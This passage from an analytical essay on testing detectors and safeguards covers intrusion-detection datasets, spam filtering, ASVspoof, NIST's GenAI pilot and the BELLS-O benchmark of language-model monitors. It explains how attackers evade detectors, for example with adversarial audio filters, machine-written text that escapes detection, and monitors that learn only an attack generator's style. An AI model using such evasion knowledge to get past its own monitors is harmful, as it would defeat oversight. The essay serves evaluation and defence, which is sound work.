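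Many systems also gave only yes-or-no answers, which yield one operating point instead of a curve. The organizers asked for graded scores in 1999. Someone at a meeting suggested that a system which recognizes an attack in four steps could report a confidence of 0.25 after the first step, 0.5 after the second, and so on. McHugh objected that this amounts to recognizing "acbd" as "abcd" with 50% confidence. Such scores would have produced a smoother curve but would not have been calibrated.

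His last major objection was to the mix of attacks. Across the training and test data, each of the four classes had between 34 and 114 attacks, although probes are by far the most common in practice. A system that detects 90% of probes, 65% of denial-of-service attacks, 70% of user-to-root attacks and 35% of remote-to-local attacks would detect 65% overall on the 1998 test mix. If nine out of ten attacks were probes and the rest kept their proportions, the same system would detect 87%, but neither figure is much use to someone mainly worried about break-ins.

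McHugh showed that the organizers had not ruled out that the simulation favored some systems, but he did not show that it had. He accepted the finding that the systems were very poor at detecting new attacks, because that finding hardly depends on the background traffic. For the same reason, he thought the organizers could have reached it with much less effort. Some participants estimated that the evaluation had taken a third to a half of their research time.

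### Clues left by the simulation

*An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (Mahoney and Chan, 2003) tested McHugh's suspicion with a detector that should not have worked. The detector checks one byte of the packet that opens a connection. During training it records which of the 256 possible values occur. Afterward it raises an alarm, at most once a minute, when a new value appears.

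The best version used the third byte of the sender's address. It found 79 of 177 attacks (45%) with 43 false alarms in the whole test, less than half the number allowed. The top four systems in the official evaluation had found between 40% and 55% of the attacks they were designed to detect. Mahoney and Chan then mixed in an equal number of hours of real traffic from a server at their university, and the detector found no attacks and raised no false alarms, because no value of that byte was new any more.

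The simulation had too little variety, as a comparison of its attack-free weeks with the university's traffic shows:

| Property of incoming traffic | Simulated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Different client addresses | 29 | 24,924 |
| Different values of the "time to live" counter | 9 | 177 |
| Different browsers and other programs requesting web pages | 5 | 807 |
| Different versions of the secure login program | 1 | 32 |

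With only 29 addresses in the training data, any new address looked suspicious, and many attacks came from new addresses. A real public web server gets new visitors all the time. Some attacks also had a "time to live" counter one lower than that of normal traffic, probably because the organizers had generated attacks and normal traffic on different machines. A test of chatbot monitors could have the same flaw if one language model wrote all the attacks and real users wrote all the harmless requests, since a monitor might learn only to recognize the model's style.

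Mahoney and Chan repeated the experiment with five more serious detectors and checked whether each detection was based on a feature that the attack would have in reality. For one detector, adding real traffic cut the detections from 87 to 30 but raised the share with a plausible explanation from 56% to 83%. They call their criteria somewhat subjective. Their real traffic came from a single server and contained some real attacks, which may have hidden a few of the simulated ones.

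The experiment doesn't prove that the leading systems of 1999 benefited from these clues. Mahoney and Chan tested only anomaly detectors, which learn what is normal and flag departures from it. They expected little effect on systems that search for signatures of known attacks, and they did not analyze the audit logs, which came from real computers.

### The organizers' answer and NIST's review

The organizers had acknowledged part of the problem. In their report on the 1999 evaluation, Lippmann and colleagues warned that the low false-alarm rates might be due to the light, steady traffic, and said they planned to check some of the best systems on live traffic. They had also asked participants to work out why their systems missed attacks and raised false alarms. McHugh, who was among those who had suggested this analysis, thought it probably did more to improve systems than the scores did.

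A fuller answer came in July 2003 in a NIST report, *An Overview of Issues in Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (NISTIR 7007), by two authors from NIST and three from Lincoln Laboratory. Mell, Hu and colleagues concede that anomaly detectors may learn artifacts of a test, such as typing speed or packet settings, and so do well without detecting real attacks. But they defend measuring false alarms per unit of time, because an evaluator often can't see what a commercial product examines before it makes a decision, and so can't count its decisions.

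This is a fair point, and operators also need the number of alerts per day to plan staffing. The figure is misleading mainly when the reader doesn't know how much traffic produced the alerts. An organizer can publish both, as McHugh had asked.

The review compares four ways of supplying background traffic:

| Background | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cheap, and shows which attacks a system knows | Gives no false-alarm rate |
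| Real | Contains the oddities of real use | Private, hard to replay, and may contain unknown attacks |
| Real, with private details removed | Organizers can share and repeat it | Removal may fail, or may destroy what detectors need |
| Simulated | Organizers can share it and know every attack in it | Costly, and networks differ too much for one simulation |

Mell and colleagues do not say which approach is best. Unknown attacks in real traffic inflate the measured false-alarm rate, as wrong labels do. They hope people can check samples of the traffic by hand but accept that some attacks will remain. Three of the eight evaluations they compare measured false alarms, all on generated traffic. The only evaluation with real background traffic, from a university network with about 10,000 machines, did not include a careful analysis of false alarms.

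They recommend datasets that many organizations can share openly, since researchers otherwise have to spend heavily on private data or make do with simple data. They also recommend studying whether testers could replay recorded attack traces instead of launching each attack anew. In their experience, preparing a single attack script took one person about a week.

### KDD Cup 1999

Sharing data also has a drawback, because people keep using it after its faults are known. The KDD Cup, a contest with 24 entrants at a 1999 data mining conference, used a processed part of the 1998 traffic as its dataset. Each record has a label and 41 features describing one connection.

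The contest counted records, whereas Lincoln Laboratory had counted each attack once, so a single flood could count for more than all the break-ins combined. Two types of flood make up about 71% of the test records, so a classifier can get a high accuracy by recognizing floods, even if it misses most of the rare attacks that give an intruder control of a machine. Tavallaee and colleagues reported in 2009 that about three quarters of the records were duplicates.

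Researchers continued to use the contest data and the original traffic for years. Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT*, still describe the 1999 traffic as widely used despite its known artifacts. One practical reason was that public collections of real traffic lacked message content, which the owners had removed for privacy, as Mahoney and Chan found when they looked for alternatives. They mixed in private traffic instead, which makes the test more realistic but prevents other researchers from repeating it exactly.

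### The TREC spam track

Spam filtering has the same privacy problem. From 2005 to 2007, NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of evaluations mostly of search systems, included a spam filter track coordinated by Gordon Cormack of the University of Waterloo.

Every filter had to support the same five commands: start up, classify a message, learn from a message labeled as good, learn from a message labeled as spam, and shut down. For each message it classified, the filter returned a verdict and a score. This common interface let one set of tools run any filter on any mailbox. Participants ran their filters on public mail themselves. For private mail, they submitted the software, as teams later did in TrojAI, and never saw the messages.

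In 2005, twelve groups submitted 44 filters, and the organizers added nine versions of open-source filters. The public collection had 92,189 messages, of which 57% were spam. There were also three private mailboxes. The first had 49,086 messages, of which 82% were spam. The other two had 170,201 and 7,006 messages, and about 11% of each was spam.

The tools presented messages in the order they arrived. Spam comes in campaigns, so if an organizer shuffled the mail, a filter could learn from the later messages of a campaign and then get credit for catching the earlier ones.

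In 2005 the filter received the correct label right after each verdict, as if the user corrected every mistake immediately. Real users read mail in batches and often don't report errors, so in 2006 the track added delayed feedback, where the filter had to classify a run of messages before it received any labels for them. A 2007 task stopped all feedback after the first 10,000 messages. Filters generally did worse with delayed feedback, so results with immediate feedback are best read as an upper limit.

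Lincoln Laboratory knew the correct labels for its data because it had launched the attacks, but the spam track's organizers had to determine theirs. They started with provisional labels, ran several filters over the mail, and had a person recheck messages where a filter disagreed with the label. This method finds many mistakes without anyone rereading the whole mailbox. However, it misses any message that the filters and the original label both got wrong, which makes the filters look slightly better than they are.

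The track reported the share of good mail that a filter blocked, $h$, and the share of spam it let through, $s$. It combined them in a logistic average $m$:

$$\ln\frac{m}{1-m} = \frac12\left(\ln\frac{h}{1-h}+\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

A filter that blocks 0.23% of good mail and lets through 0.95% of spam gets $m = 0.47\%$. If the scores of good mail and spam follow logistic curves of equal width, which look much like bell curves, moving the threshold leaves $m$ unchanged. $m$ therefore measures how well the filter separates the two kinds of mail, similar to the separation $d$ on a DET plot. But it treats the two errors symmetrically, whereas most people would rather see some extra spam than lose a good message.

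The track also reported the area above the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random spam message gets a lower score than a random good one. It also gave the share of spam that gets through when the filter is set to block only 0.1% of good mail.

The filter that did best on the public mail in 2005 came from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. It used data compression methods to judge whether a message looked more like earlier spam or earlier good mail. Its area above the curve was about 0.02%, which means it put a spam message and a good message in the wrong order in about one pair in 5,000. This error was several times larger on the private mailboxes.

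The gap may have come from how the organizers made the public collection. The good mail came from Enron, an energy company whose emails a US regulator had published. The organizers added spam that they had collected later and altered it to look as if it had arrived at Enron at the same time. Any trace of the alteration could have helped a filter identify the spam, as the "time to live" counter did for attacks in the simulated network. Only testing on the private mailboxes revealed the gap, but those mailboxes also had different users and a different mix of mail, so the gap alone doesn't show that filters used such traces.

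Private mail limits the size of a test. The smallest mailbox had only 775 spam messages, and a filter that let 1% of them through would make about eight errors, far fewer than the 30 that Doddington's rule requires. The largest had about 150,000 good messages, enough to measure a 0.1% blocking rate well, but a rate measured on one mailbox may not hold for others.

### Opponents who respond

Neither campaign let an attacker see what a detector had caught and then try again. Lincoln Laboratory came closest with its disguised attacks in 1999, but it responded only once, after a year, and also had to keep the test fair to all participants. The drop in detection shows that systems that do well on a fixed set of attacks can be easy to evade, but the test didn't measure how many attempts an attacker would need.

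The spam track used messages that real spammers had written to get past the filters of the day, and the time order of the messages preserved changes in the spammers' methods. However, the spammers had written them before the tested filters ran. A filter that relied on a clue that spammers did not yet have reason to hide would do very well in the test, but might do much worse once many people used it. The filter could also learn from every message it got wrong, while a spammer whose message was blocked could not reword it and try again.

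Mell and colleagues describe an earlier exercise that did include live attackers. In 1997 MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, tested seven intrusion detection systems in two phases, and the attackers could practice in the first. Once they knew which signatures the systems searched for, they could create attacks that the systems did not detect. The results were mainly qualitative, so there is no rate to compare with those of 1998 and 1999.

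A simulated network is well suited to this kind of test because attackers can try repeatedly without harming anyone or reading anyone's mail. Recorded mail is a poor fit because later messages are already fixed and can't change in response to the filter.

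## ASVspoof and NIST GenAI: attack builders as participants

Unlike recorded mail, people who build attacks for a test can react to a filter, so two series of campaigns recruit attack builders as well as detector teams. ASVspoof, which speech researchers run without NIST, tests detectors of fake speech. NIST's GenAI program began in 2024 by testing systems that write text against systems that try to recognize machine-written text.

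Fake speech threatens anyone who identifies people by voice, such as a bank with telephone customers. An attacker can have a program speak any sentence in a customer's voice, convert their own voice into the customer's, or replay a recording of the customer. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the first edition of ASVspoof, in 2015, covered synthetic and converted speech, and the second, in 2017, covered replay. It also raises the concern that very clean recordings, with little noise or compression, had been used for a long time.

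ASVspoof 5, which ran in 2024, addressed this concern. Its genuine speech comes from audiobooks that almost 2,000 volunteers recorded at home, while earlier editions mostly used recordings of about 100 people in one sound-treated room.

### Building attacks against stand-in detectors

ASVspoof's organizers hold back attack types as well as recordings. Eight attack types appear in the training set, eight others in the development set and 16 more in the test set, and no speaker appears in more than one set. NIST's test of face-attack detectors also kept its attack types secret, but the evaluator chose them, whereas ASVspoof gets its attacks from outside experts in speech synthesis. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) reports that members of 18 teams worked on the data for two and a half years.

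A first group of contributors built eight speech synthesizers, which produced the fake speech in the training set. The organizers then used this training set to build surrogate detectors, stand-ins for the unknown detectors that participants would later enter. A second group built other synthesizers and voice converters using speech from different speakers. These contributors could upload up to 500 fakes at a time to an online platform, see how well they fooled the surrogate detectors and a surrogate speaker recognition system, and adjust their methods. Finally, they used the tuned systems to clone a new set of voices for the development and test sets.

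Seven of the 16 test attacks also pass the fake speech through a specially trained filter. One such filter, Malafide, slightly distorts the sound to make a known detector as likely as possible to classify the speech as genuine. Another, Malacopula, does the same against a speaker recognition system.

This setup assumes that an attacker can't query the real detector but can practice on public ones. That assumption is realistic for many attackers, and the setup lets the organizers finish the attacks before any participant has built a detector. Although the 16 test attacks have their own numbers, at least eight are variants of attacks in the development set or build on such variants. One, for example, is a development-set synthesizer with a different final stage.

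Outsiders also have trouble repeating the work. For ethical reasons, the organizers don't publish their protocols for generating attacks, though researchers can request them. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists partly undisclosed attack methods and uncertain label quality in crowdsourced data among the edition's limitations.

### Results on unseen attacks

ASVspoof treats genuine speech as the target, so its papers call it a miss when the detector rejects a genuine recording. For a safeguard, the fake is the more natural target. A miss is then a fake that gets through, and a false alarm is a genuine recording that the detector flags. In these terms, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) sets the prior of a fake at 5%, the cost of a miss at 10 and the cost of a false alarm at 1. NIST's normalized formula then gives β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9,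 far below the 99 and 199 of the 2024 speaker evaluation.

Teams could enter a closed condition, which allowed only the supplied training data, or an open one, which also allowed models already trained on other speech.

| Detector | Equal error rate | Minimum cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 29.1% | 0.711 | 0.930 |
| Winner, closed condition | 8.6% | 0.244 | 0.996 |
| Winner, open condition | 2.6% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
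| Third place, open condition | 3.4% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

The baselines had done well on earlier editions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the baselines did poorly here because the recordings were noisier and the attacks stronger. Another likely reason is that the baselines share two designs with the surrogates and were trained on much the same data, so the contributors had in effect practiced on the baselines.

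The winner of the open condition separated fakes from genuine speech best, but its actual cost was the same as that of having no detector. Its scores all lay between 0 and 1, above the organizers' threshold of −ln 1.9 = −0.64 for accepting a recording as genuine, so it accepted every fake. Of the 34 entries in the open condition, 14 had an actual cost of exactly 1. The ranking used minimum cost, so a high actual cost did not lower a team's rank. Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026), in *ASVspoof 5*, show that a one-line conversion from probabilities to log odds fixes most of the problem for the winner, and they are considering a main metric that depends on calibration for future editions.

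Newer attacks weren't always harder to detect. In the closed condition, the hardest was MaryTTS, an old synthesizer that joins snippets of recorded speech, while two recent neural systems were among the easiest. In the open condition, MaryTTS became one of the easiest. The hardest there was a pretrained copy of YourTTS that anyone can download, even though the development set contained a system of the same design trained on other data. Adding the Malafide filter to a synthesizer made its speech substantially harder to detect in the closed condition, but the gap between ordinary and filtered attacks was much smaller in the open condition.

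None of the attacks in the test set appeared in the training set, so these results can't be used to compare seen and unseen attacks directly. They do show that good detectors can handle new attacks made from the same kind of recordings. Detection is much harder when the recordings change as well. After the challenge, Wang and colleagues asked the five best teams in the open condition to run their detectors on samples from other datasets, and four agreed.

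| Test data | Equal error rates of the four detectors |
|---|---|
| ASVspoof 5 | 3.3–4.3% |
| ASVspoof 2015 | 10.4–12.3% |
| ASVspoof 2019, synthetic and converted speech | 16.3–26.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, telephone transmission | 13.1–25.6% |
| ASVspoof 2021, compressed deepfakes | 10.6–14.9% |
| Celebrities and politicians, from the internet | 6.9–14.7% |

Even the fakes from 2015, made with older technology, caused about three times as many errors as those from 2024. The datasets differ in speakers, microphones and attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. More varied training data helped only somewhat. The organizers trained another detector on several combinations of ASVspoof data and tried it on 14 test sets. Even with the best combination, the detector had an equal error rate of 12.7% on the pooled sets.

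### The tandem detection cost

A bank cares about a fake voice only if its speaker recognition system would accept it. That system already rejects a crude fake that sounds nothing like the customer, so a detector that also catches it adds little. The tandem detection cost, which ASVspoof introduced as its main metric in 2019, therefore scores the errors of the detector and the speaker recognition system together.

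Suppose the speaker system rejects a share $r$ of genuine customers. It accepts a share $a$ of ordinary impostors, who use their own voices, and a share $s$ of fakes. The detector has a false-alarm rate $f$ and a miss rate $m$. The combination lets someone in only if both parts accept the recording. If the two parts make their mistakes independently, then

- it rejects a customer with probability $r+(1-r)f$,
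- it accepts an impostor with probability $a(1-f)$,
- it accepts a fake with probability $s\,m$.

Each error then counts according to its cost and how often it can occur. ASVspoof 5 assumes that 94.05% of callers are customers, 0.95% are impostors and 5% are fakes. Rejecting a customer costs 1 and accepting either kind of intruder costs 10. The expected cost per caller is

$$C = 0.9405\,[\,r+(1-r)f\,] + 0.095\,a(1-f) + 0.5\,s\,m$$

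The organizers' speaker system had an equal error rate of about 5% on real voices. With $r = a = 0.05$ the formula becomes

$$C = 0.052 + 0.889\,f + 0.5\,s\,m$$

The first term is the cost of the speaker system's errors on real voices, which the detector can't remove. The detector's miss rate appears only in the last term, multiplied by $s$, so an attack the speaker system always rejects adds nothing.

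For example, suppose half of the fakes are convincing clones, which the speaker system accepts 80% of the time, and half are crude, which it accepts 2% of the time. Two detectors each flag 2% of genuine speech but catch different fakes:

| | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing clones missed | 10% | 40% |
| Crude fakes missed | 60% | 2% |
| All fakes missed | 35% | 21% |
| Cost of the detector alone (β = 1.9) | 0.39 | 0.25 |
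| Fakes that get past both systems | 4.6% | 16% |
| Cost of the whole system | 0.093 | 0.150 |

Y looks clearly better when the detectors are judged alone, but X is better in the bank's system, where catching a convincing clone is worth 40 times as much as catching a crude fake. The cost would be 0.257 with no detector and 0.052 with a perfect one. X removes about 80% of that difference, and Y removes about half.

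An evaluator has to multiply $s$ and $m$ separately for each type of attack, or count what happens to each recording. Multiplying overall averages ranks the detectors in the wrong order here. The speaker system accepts 41% of all fakes, and 0.41 × 0.35 for X is larger than 0.41 × 0.21 for Y. Using averages assumes that a detector misses convincing and crude fakes at the same rate, but X and Y differ in how their misses are split between the two.

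The protected system also changes how much false alarms matter. In this example, one percentage point of false-alarm rate counts as much as 0.889/(0.5 × 0.41) = 4.3 points of miss rate, up from 1.9 for the detector alone. Similarly, if a chatbot refuses many harmful requests by itself, its monitor is useful mainly for the ones the chatbot would have answered.

For the combined track in 2024, the organizers adopted a simpler main metric that does not assume independence. It counts only final decisions, adding 1.58 times the share of customers rejected, 0.16 times the share of impostors accepted and 0.84 times the share of fakes accepted, so lower scores are better. The organizers' speaker system scored 0.687 without a detector and 0.681 with a baseline detector, so the detector barely helped. The best entries scored 0.281 in the closed condition and 0.076 in the open one.

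The two metrics can rank teams differently. In the closed condition, team T24 had a lower cost than T47 on final decisions (0.295 against 0.317). But when Wang and colleagues paired each team's detector with the organizers' speaker verification system, T47 had the lower tandem cost (0.526 against 0.618). A bank that already has a speaker verification system and wants to add a detector would care more about the second comparison.

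### Silence at the ends of recordings

In some earlier ASVspoof data, the length of the silence before and after the speech helped predict whether a recording was fake. A detector could exploit this without learning anything about synthetic voices, much as Mahoney and Chan's detector exploited address bytes in simulated network traffic. A detector that relied on silence would fail as soon as an attacker added or cut a little of it.

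When preparing the new data, Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts and found five: the silence at the start, the silence at the end, the total length, the average energy and the height of the loudest peak. Some attack programs always scaled their output so that the loudest peak was exactly 1.0, which was rare in genuine recordings. One synthesizer left shorter silences than human readers do.

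The organizers processed genuine and fake recordings the same way. They scaled every recording to the same peak, cut the silence at each end at a random point, and kept a random stretch of 4 to 10 seconds. Afterward, the genuine and fake recordings had similar energy. The organizers also deleted details such as the audiobook's title.

The organizers processed the development and test sets to reduce the shortcuts but deliberately left them in the training set. A detector that learns to rely on silence therefore does well in training and poorly in the test. This protects only against the shortcuts the organizers thought to check.

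Participants also raised a problem with the labels. Some genuine test recordings went through a neural network that compresses sound, which can leave traces like those of a speech synthesizer. A detector that flags such a recording is marked wrong, although it has correctly detected a neural network's output.

### NIST's GenAI pilot

ASVspoof's contributors help make the test but don't compete in it, whereas in the GenAI pilot NIST scored the attack builders as well. Generator teams received topics with about 25 news articles each, and their systems had to write a summary of at most 250 words that nobody could tell from a human one. Detector teams saw only the summaries, and their systems scored each from 0 (human) to 1 (AI). *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports 172 registrations, but only 14 organizations took part. Six generator teams made 48 valid submissions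 and 11 detector teams made 348 (a count that includes one baseline from NIST).

NIST supplied the first machine-written summaries itself, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generator teams' first summaries went into the second detector round, and their revised ones into the third.

NIST scored detectors mainly by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC hides poor calibration, NIST also used the Brier score, the average squared distance between the score and the truth. NIST computes it separately for each kind of text:

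$$\text{Brier}_T = \text{average of } (1-p)^2 \text{ over AI text}, \qquad \text{Brier}_N = \text{average of } p^2 \text{ over human text}$$

A detector that always answers 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25 on both AI and human summaries. One that gives every AI summary 0.02 and every human summary 0.01 has a perfect AUC but a Brier score of 0.96 on the AI summaries. Unlike the cross-entropy used in TrojAI, the Brier score never exceeds 1, which limits how much one confident mistake can raise the average.

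In *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, Lee and Iyer (2025) count a detector submission as beating a generator submission if the detector's AUC is above 0.5 and its Brier score on the AI text is below 0.25.

| Detector round | Human summaries | AI summaries | Outside detector teams | Submissions | Pairings won by detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 64 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
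| 2 | 100 | 430 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | 180 | 1,503 | 6 | 161 | 76% |

This rule is lenient because it ignores the Brier score for human text. A detector that gave nearly everything a score close to 1 could win with an AUC of 0.51 while flagging almost every human author. At least one submission gave every summary a score of exactly 1, and Lee and Iyer want to remove such entries from future analyses.

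Detectors probably improved, as Iyer and colleagues infer from the rising AUC values, but other things changed too. Five of the 11 teams had left by the third round, and 530 of its 1,683 summaries had already appeared in the second. In the final round, one company made 92 of the 161 detector submissions, and another supplied 29 of the 50 sets of AI text. About a third of the pairings therefore matched these two companies, so if every pairing counts equally, the 76% depends heavily on how the first company's detectors did against the second's text.

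The test was also too small to measure low false-alarm rates. With 180 human summaries, a detector could flag none of them and still have a true false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That rate would be high for a university checking thousands of honest essays.

### Which generators escaped

For the third round, Iyer and colleagues list 27 pairings of a generator and a detector in which the generator evaded detection almost completely. In each, the detector had an AUC of 0.5 or less and a Brier score of at least 0.99 on the generator's text. The list includes all six generator teams and GPT-4 but only ten detector submissions, so many of these cases are due to a few weak detectors. NIST highlights three generator submissions, two from an academic team and one from a company.

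One of the academic team's submissions evaded four detector submissions. Against one of them, the AUC was 0.008, meaning the detector rated almost all of the team's summaries as more human than the real human summaries. This text can still be distinguished from human writing, since a defender with a few labeled examples could catch nearly all of it by treating extremely low scores as suspicious. An AUC near 0.5 is harder to defend against because the scores then contain little usable information.

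Detectors could be excellent against some generators and no better than chance against others. One submission had an AUC of 0.997 against seven sets of text from a single company, and 0.497 against two other sets from the same company. Its other scores are consistent with flagging one of the 180 human summaries as AI-written, along with everything in the first seven sets and nothing in the other two. Averaging over the nine sets would give an AUC of 0.89, which matches neither result. By contrast, the detector from a company that made only one submission in the final round was nearly perfect against 26 of the 50 sets, including GPT-4's.

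NIST acknowledges that the pilot covered only summaries and left out text that people and AI write together. Lee and Iyer warn that their results are descriptive, without estimates of uncertainty, and apply to real use only as far as the test data resemble it. They also wanted more developers of the most advanced models to take part, since a detector's success against weaker generators may not last.

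GenAI also had no equivalent of the tandem cost. A generator could evade detection by writing an odd or useless summary, just as a crude fake voice might evade a detector but fail to fool the bank. NIST planned automatic measures of summary quality, but in its published results it judged generators only by the detectors' scores.

### The 2026 challenges

The next text challenge partly addresses this by considering whether readers would believe the text. NIST's *GenAI* page for 2026 describes three roles. Generator teams submit a complete model in a container. Prompter teams write instructions for those models, some meant to produce accurate text and others to produce text that is misleading but believable. Detector teams judge whether an AI wrote each text and predict what share of the public would believe its main message. Separating prompting from model building could bring in more attackers,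 because a prompter doesn't need to develop a model.

Progress has been slow. NIST posted the first plan in September 2025 and closed registration at the end of April 2026. It scheduled a dry run for September and October but had set no dates for the two main phases. By late October 2026, NIST listed two challenges as ongoing, the text challenge and one on embedding and detecting image watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a picture as AI-made. But it still said the text dry-run submissions and the watermark evaluation plan would be available soon. Challenges on AI-made images and audio were still to come.

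### Does this measure adaptation?

Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, both designs capture some of the ways attackers adapt. ASVspoof's contributors changed their attacks after seeing detector scores, and GenAI's generator teams could revise their systems between rounds. But in both campaigns the attackers adapted slowly, and the defenders had the last turn.

The GenAI pilot ran from April 2024 to January 2025 and gave each generator team one chance to respond to the detectors. Within a round, the generated text stayed fixed while detector teams submitted repeatedly. NIST ended the pilot after the third detector round, so no generator team could respond to the detectors that won 76% of the pairings. A fourth round with new text might have lowered that figure considerably. ASVspoof's attackers never tested their attacks against the participants' detectors, and its editions are two or three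 years apart. By contrast, someone attacking a chatbot can see a refusal and try a new wording within a minute.

There were also few attack builders. Only three generator teams returned for the second generator round, and all three also entered detectors. A team that enters both has a reason to generate text that only its own detector can catch. NIST excluded pairings of a team's detector with its own generator, so the team couldn't raise its own detector's score this way, but its generator would still lower the scores of rival detectors.

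Volunteers may be stronger or weaker than real opponents. ASVspoof's contributors are experts in speech synthesis, and few criminals could build what they built. But they gain no money from a successful fake and have no reason to spend months on one victim. In the open condition, the attack that was hardest to detect was free to download, which suggests that expertise may matter less than expected. An attacker who tries several public programs might do as well as an expert who tunes one.

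The number of attempts an attacker needs to get past a given detector would directly measure adaptation. ASVspoof's upload platform could in principle have recorded this for the surrogates. But the contributors worked independently, and Wang and colleagues write that they can't reliably estimate how much tuning went into each attack. A detector's miss rate on those attacks therefore doesn't show how many attempts it took to produce a fake that got through.

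## How safeguards for language models are tested today

Nobody runs recurring NIST-style evaluations of language-model monitors. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, states that there is "no common standard for evaluating these models". Research groups and companies each collect their own prompts, run the monitors themselves and pick their own measures.

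One number makes their results easier to compare. When β is above 1, a monitor is worth having only if its normalized cost is below 1:

$$P_{miss} + \beta P_{fa} < 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \beta < \frac{1-P_{miss}}{P_{fa}}$$

The right-hand side, the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, is the break-even β. A monitor that catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones has a break-even β of 95. An operator whose β is 100 would do slightly better with no monitor.

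### BELLS-O: building the test

The broadest recent comparison of safeguards is part of a series called BELLS. Dorn, Variengien and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a framework that would also test safeguards on kinds of failure that were new to them. In the 2025 results, by Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, general-purpose language models that were simply asked whether a request was harmful did better than commercial monitors.

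*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are specialized monitors and others are general-purpose models prompted to act as monitors. The test covers three tasks: spotting plainly harmful requests or answers (content moderation), spotting harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training (jailbreak detection), and spotting instructions planted in a text to take control of the model that reads it (prompt-injection detection). *BELLS-O* measured each system's detection rate, false-alarm rate, delay and price.

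The set of requests for content moderation has 300 harmless prompts and 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories, such as cyberattacks and self-harm. For most categories, the team wrote 30 of the 100 prompts, took 40 from older datasets and generated 30 with a language model. Two authors approved every prompt. They left out borderline cases, which makes the labels reliable but the task easier than real moderation.

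The set of answers was harder to make because few collections of truly harmful answers exist. A language model wrote the 1,000 harmful exchanges and the answers in the 300 harmless ones. One author checked every harmless exchange but only 200 of the harmful ones.

In the first run, a small model from the French company Mistral detected about 97% of harmful prompts, outperforming the other systems by a wide margin. This was suspicious because an uncensored Mistral model had generated the synthetic prompts. The team had a different model reword those 380 prompts, and the Mistral monitor's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. The drop of three percentage points across 1,100 prompts amounts to 33 prompts, or nearly 9% of the reworded ones. The monitor had apparently been detecting the writing style of a related model, much as Mahoney and Chan's detector had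 picked up the quirks of a simulated network.

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so Waibl and colleagues ran content moderation five times and averaged the results. Repeated runs show how consistent a monitor is, but they add no new prompts, so the team rightly computed its 95% intervals from the 1,100 harmful prompts rather than the 5,500 answers.

The team compared leading systems with a paired test, which looks only at the prompts on which two systems disagree. Suppose one system catches 22 more prompts than another. If the two disagree on 40 prompts, the split is 31 to 9, which is very unlikely to be luck. If they disagree on 100, the split is 61 to 39, which isn't convincing once the team allows for making ten comparisons. This is why, of two systems that both detected 92.9%, one was significantly worse than the leader and the other was not.

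### What 300 harmless prompts can show

The table gives results on harmful requests for six of the 24 systems. The last column uses the upper end of the interval for the false-alarm rate.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate (95% interval) | Break-even β | Break-even β, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 94.9% | 0.0% (0–1.3%) | No limit | 73 |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 93.5% | 0.3% (0.1–1.9%) | 312 | 49 |
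| Ministral 3B, prompted | 92.9% | 1.7% (0.7–3.8%) | 55 | 24 |
| Lakera Guard | 89.6% | 20.3% (16.2–25.2%) | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70.4% | 2.0% (0.9–4.3%) | 35 | 16 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% (0–1.3%) | No limit | 14 |

The leading system, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, flagged none of the 300 harmless prompts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.3%. At β = 99, the lower of the two values in NIST's 2024 speaker evaluation, the test therefore can't show that Qwen3Guard is better than having no monitor. The same is true of the other 23 systems, since none has a better combination of detection rate and interval.

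Sorting by detection rate also doesn't show how much the order depends on β. ShieldGemma comes last in the full table, but at β = 99 its measured cost is 0.82, lower than Ministral's 1.75, because it almost never raises an alarm. The intervals are too wide to draw firm conclusions from that reversal, but an operator for whom harm is rare would want to know that it is possible.

Waibl and colleagues do not combine their four measures into one score because, they argue, the right balance depends on the use. That is a fair reason to publish the rates separately. But without a single score, vendors have no declared target to tune for, like the one NIST's cost function gave speaker recognition researchers.

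Each general-purpose model got the same short prompt, and the choice of prompt affected accuracy by more than the leading models differed from one another. In separate trials, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 86.1% with one of two longer prompts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 74.5% to 84.5% with either. Using a common prompt is neutral, but the scores then depend on the prompt as well as the model. In a NIST campaign, each team would have chosen its own prompt using development data.

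NIST also rejects incomplete submissions, whereas the BELLS-O rates leave out prompts for which a system gave no verdict. One model, gpt-oss-20b, gave no verdict for about 20% of the requests. If those requests were harder than the rest, its detection rate of 61.9% is too high.

The specialized monitors are clearly faster. Qwen3Guard took 0.19 seconds per request, while GPT-5.2 took 1.04. Price depends mostly on how the operator runs the model. Handling requests in batches cut Qwen3Guard's cost per 1,000 requests from about 13 cents to less than half a cent.

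### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

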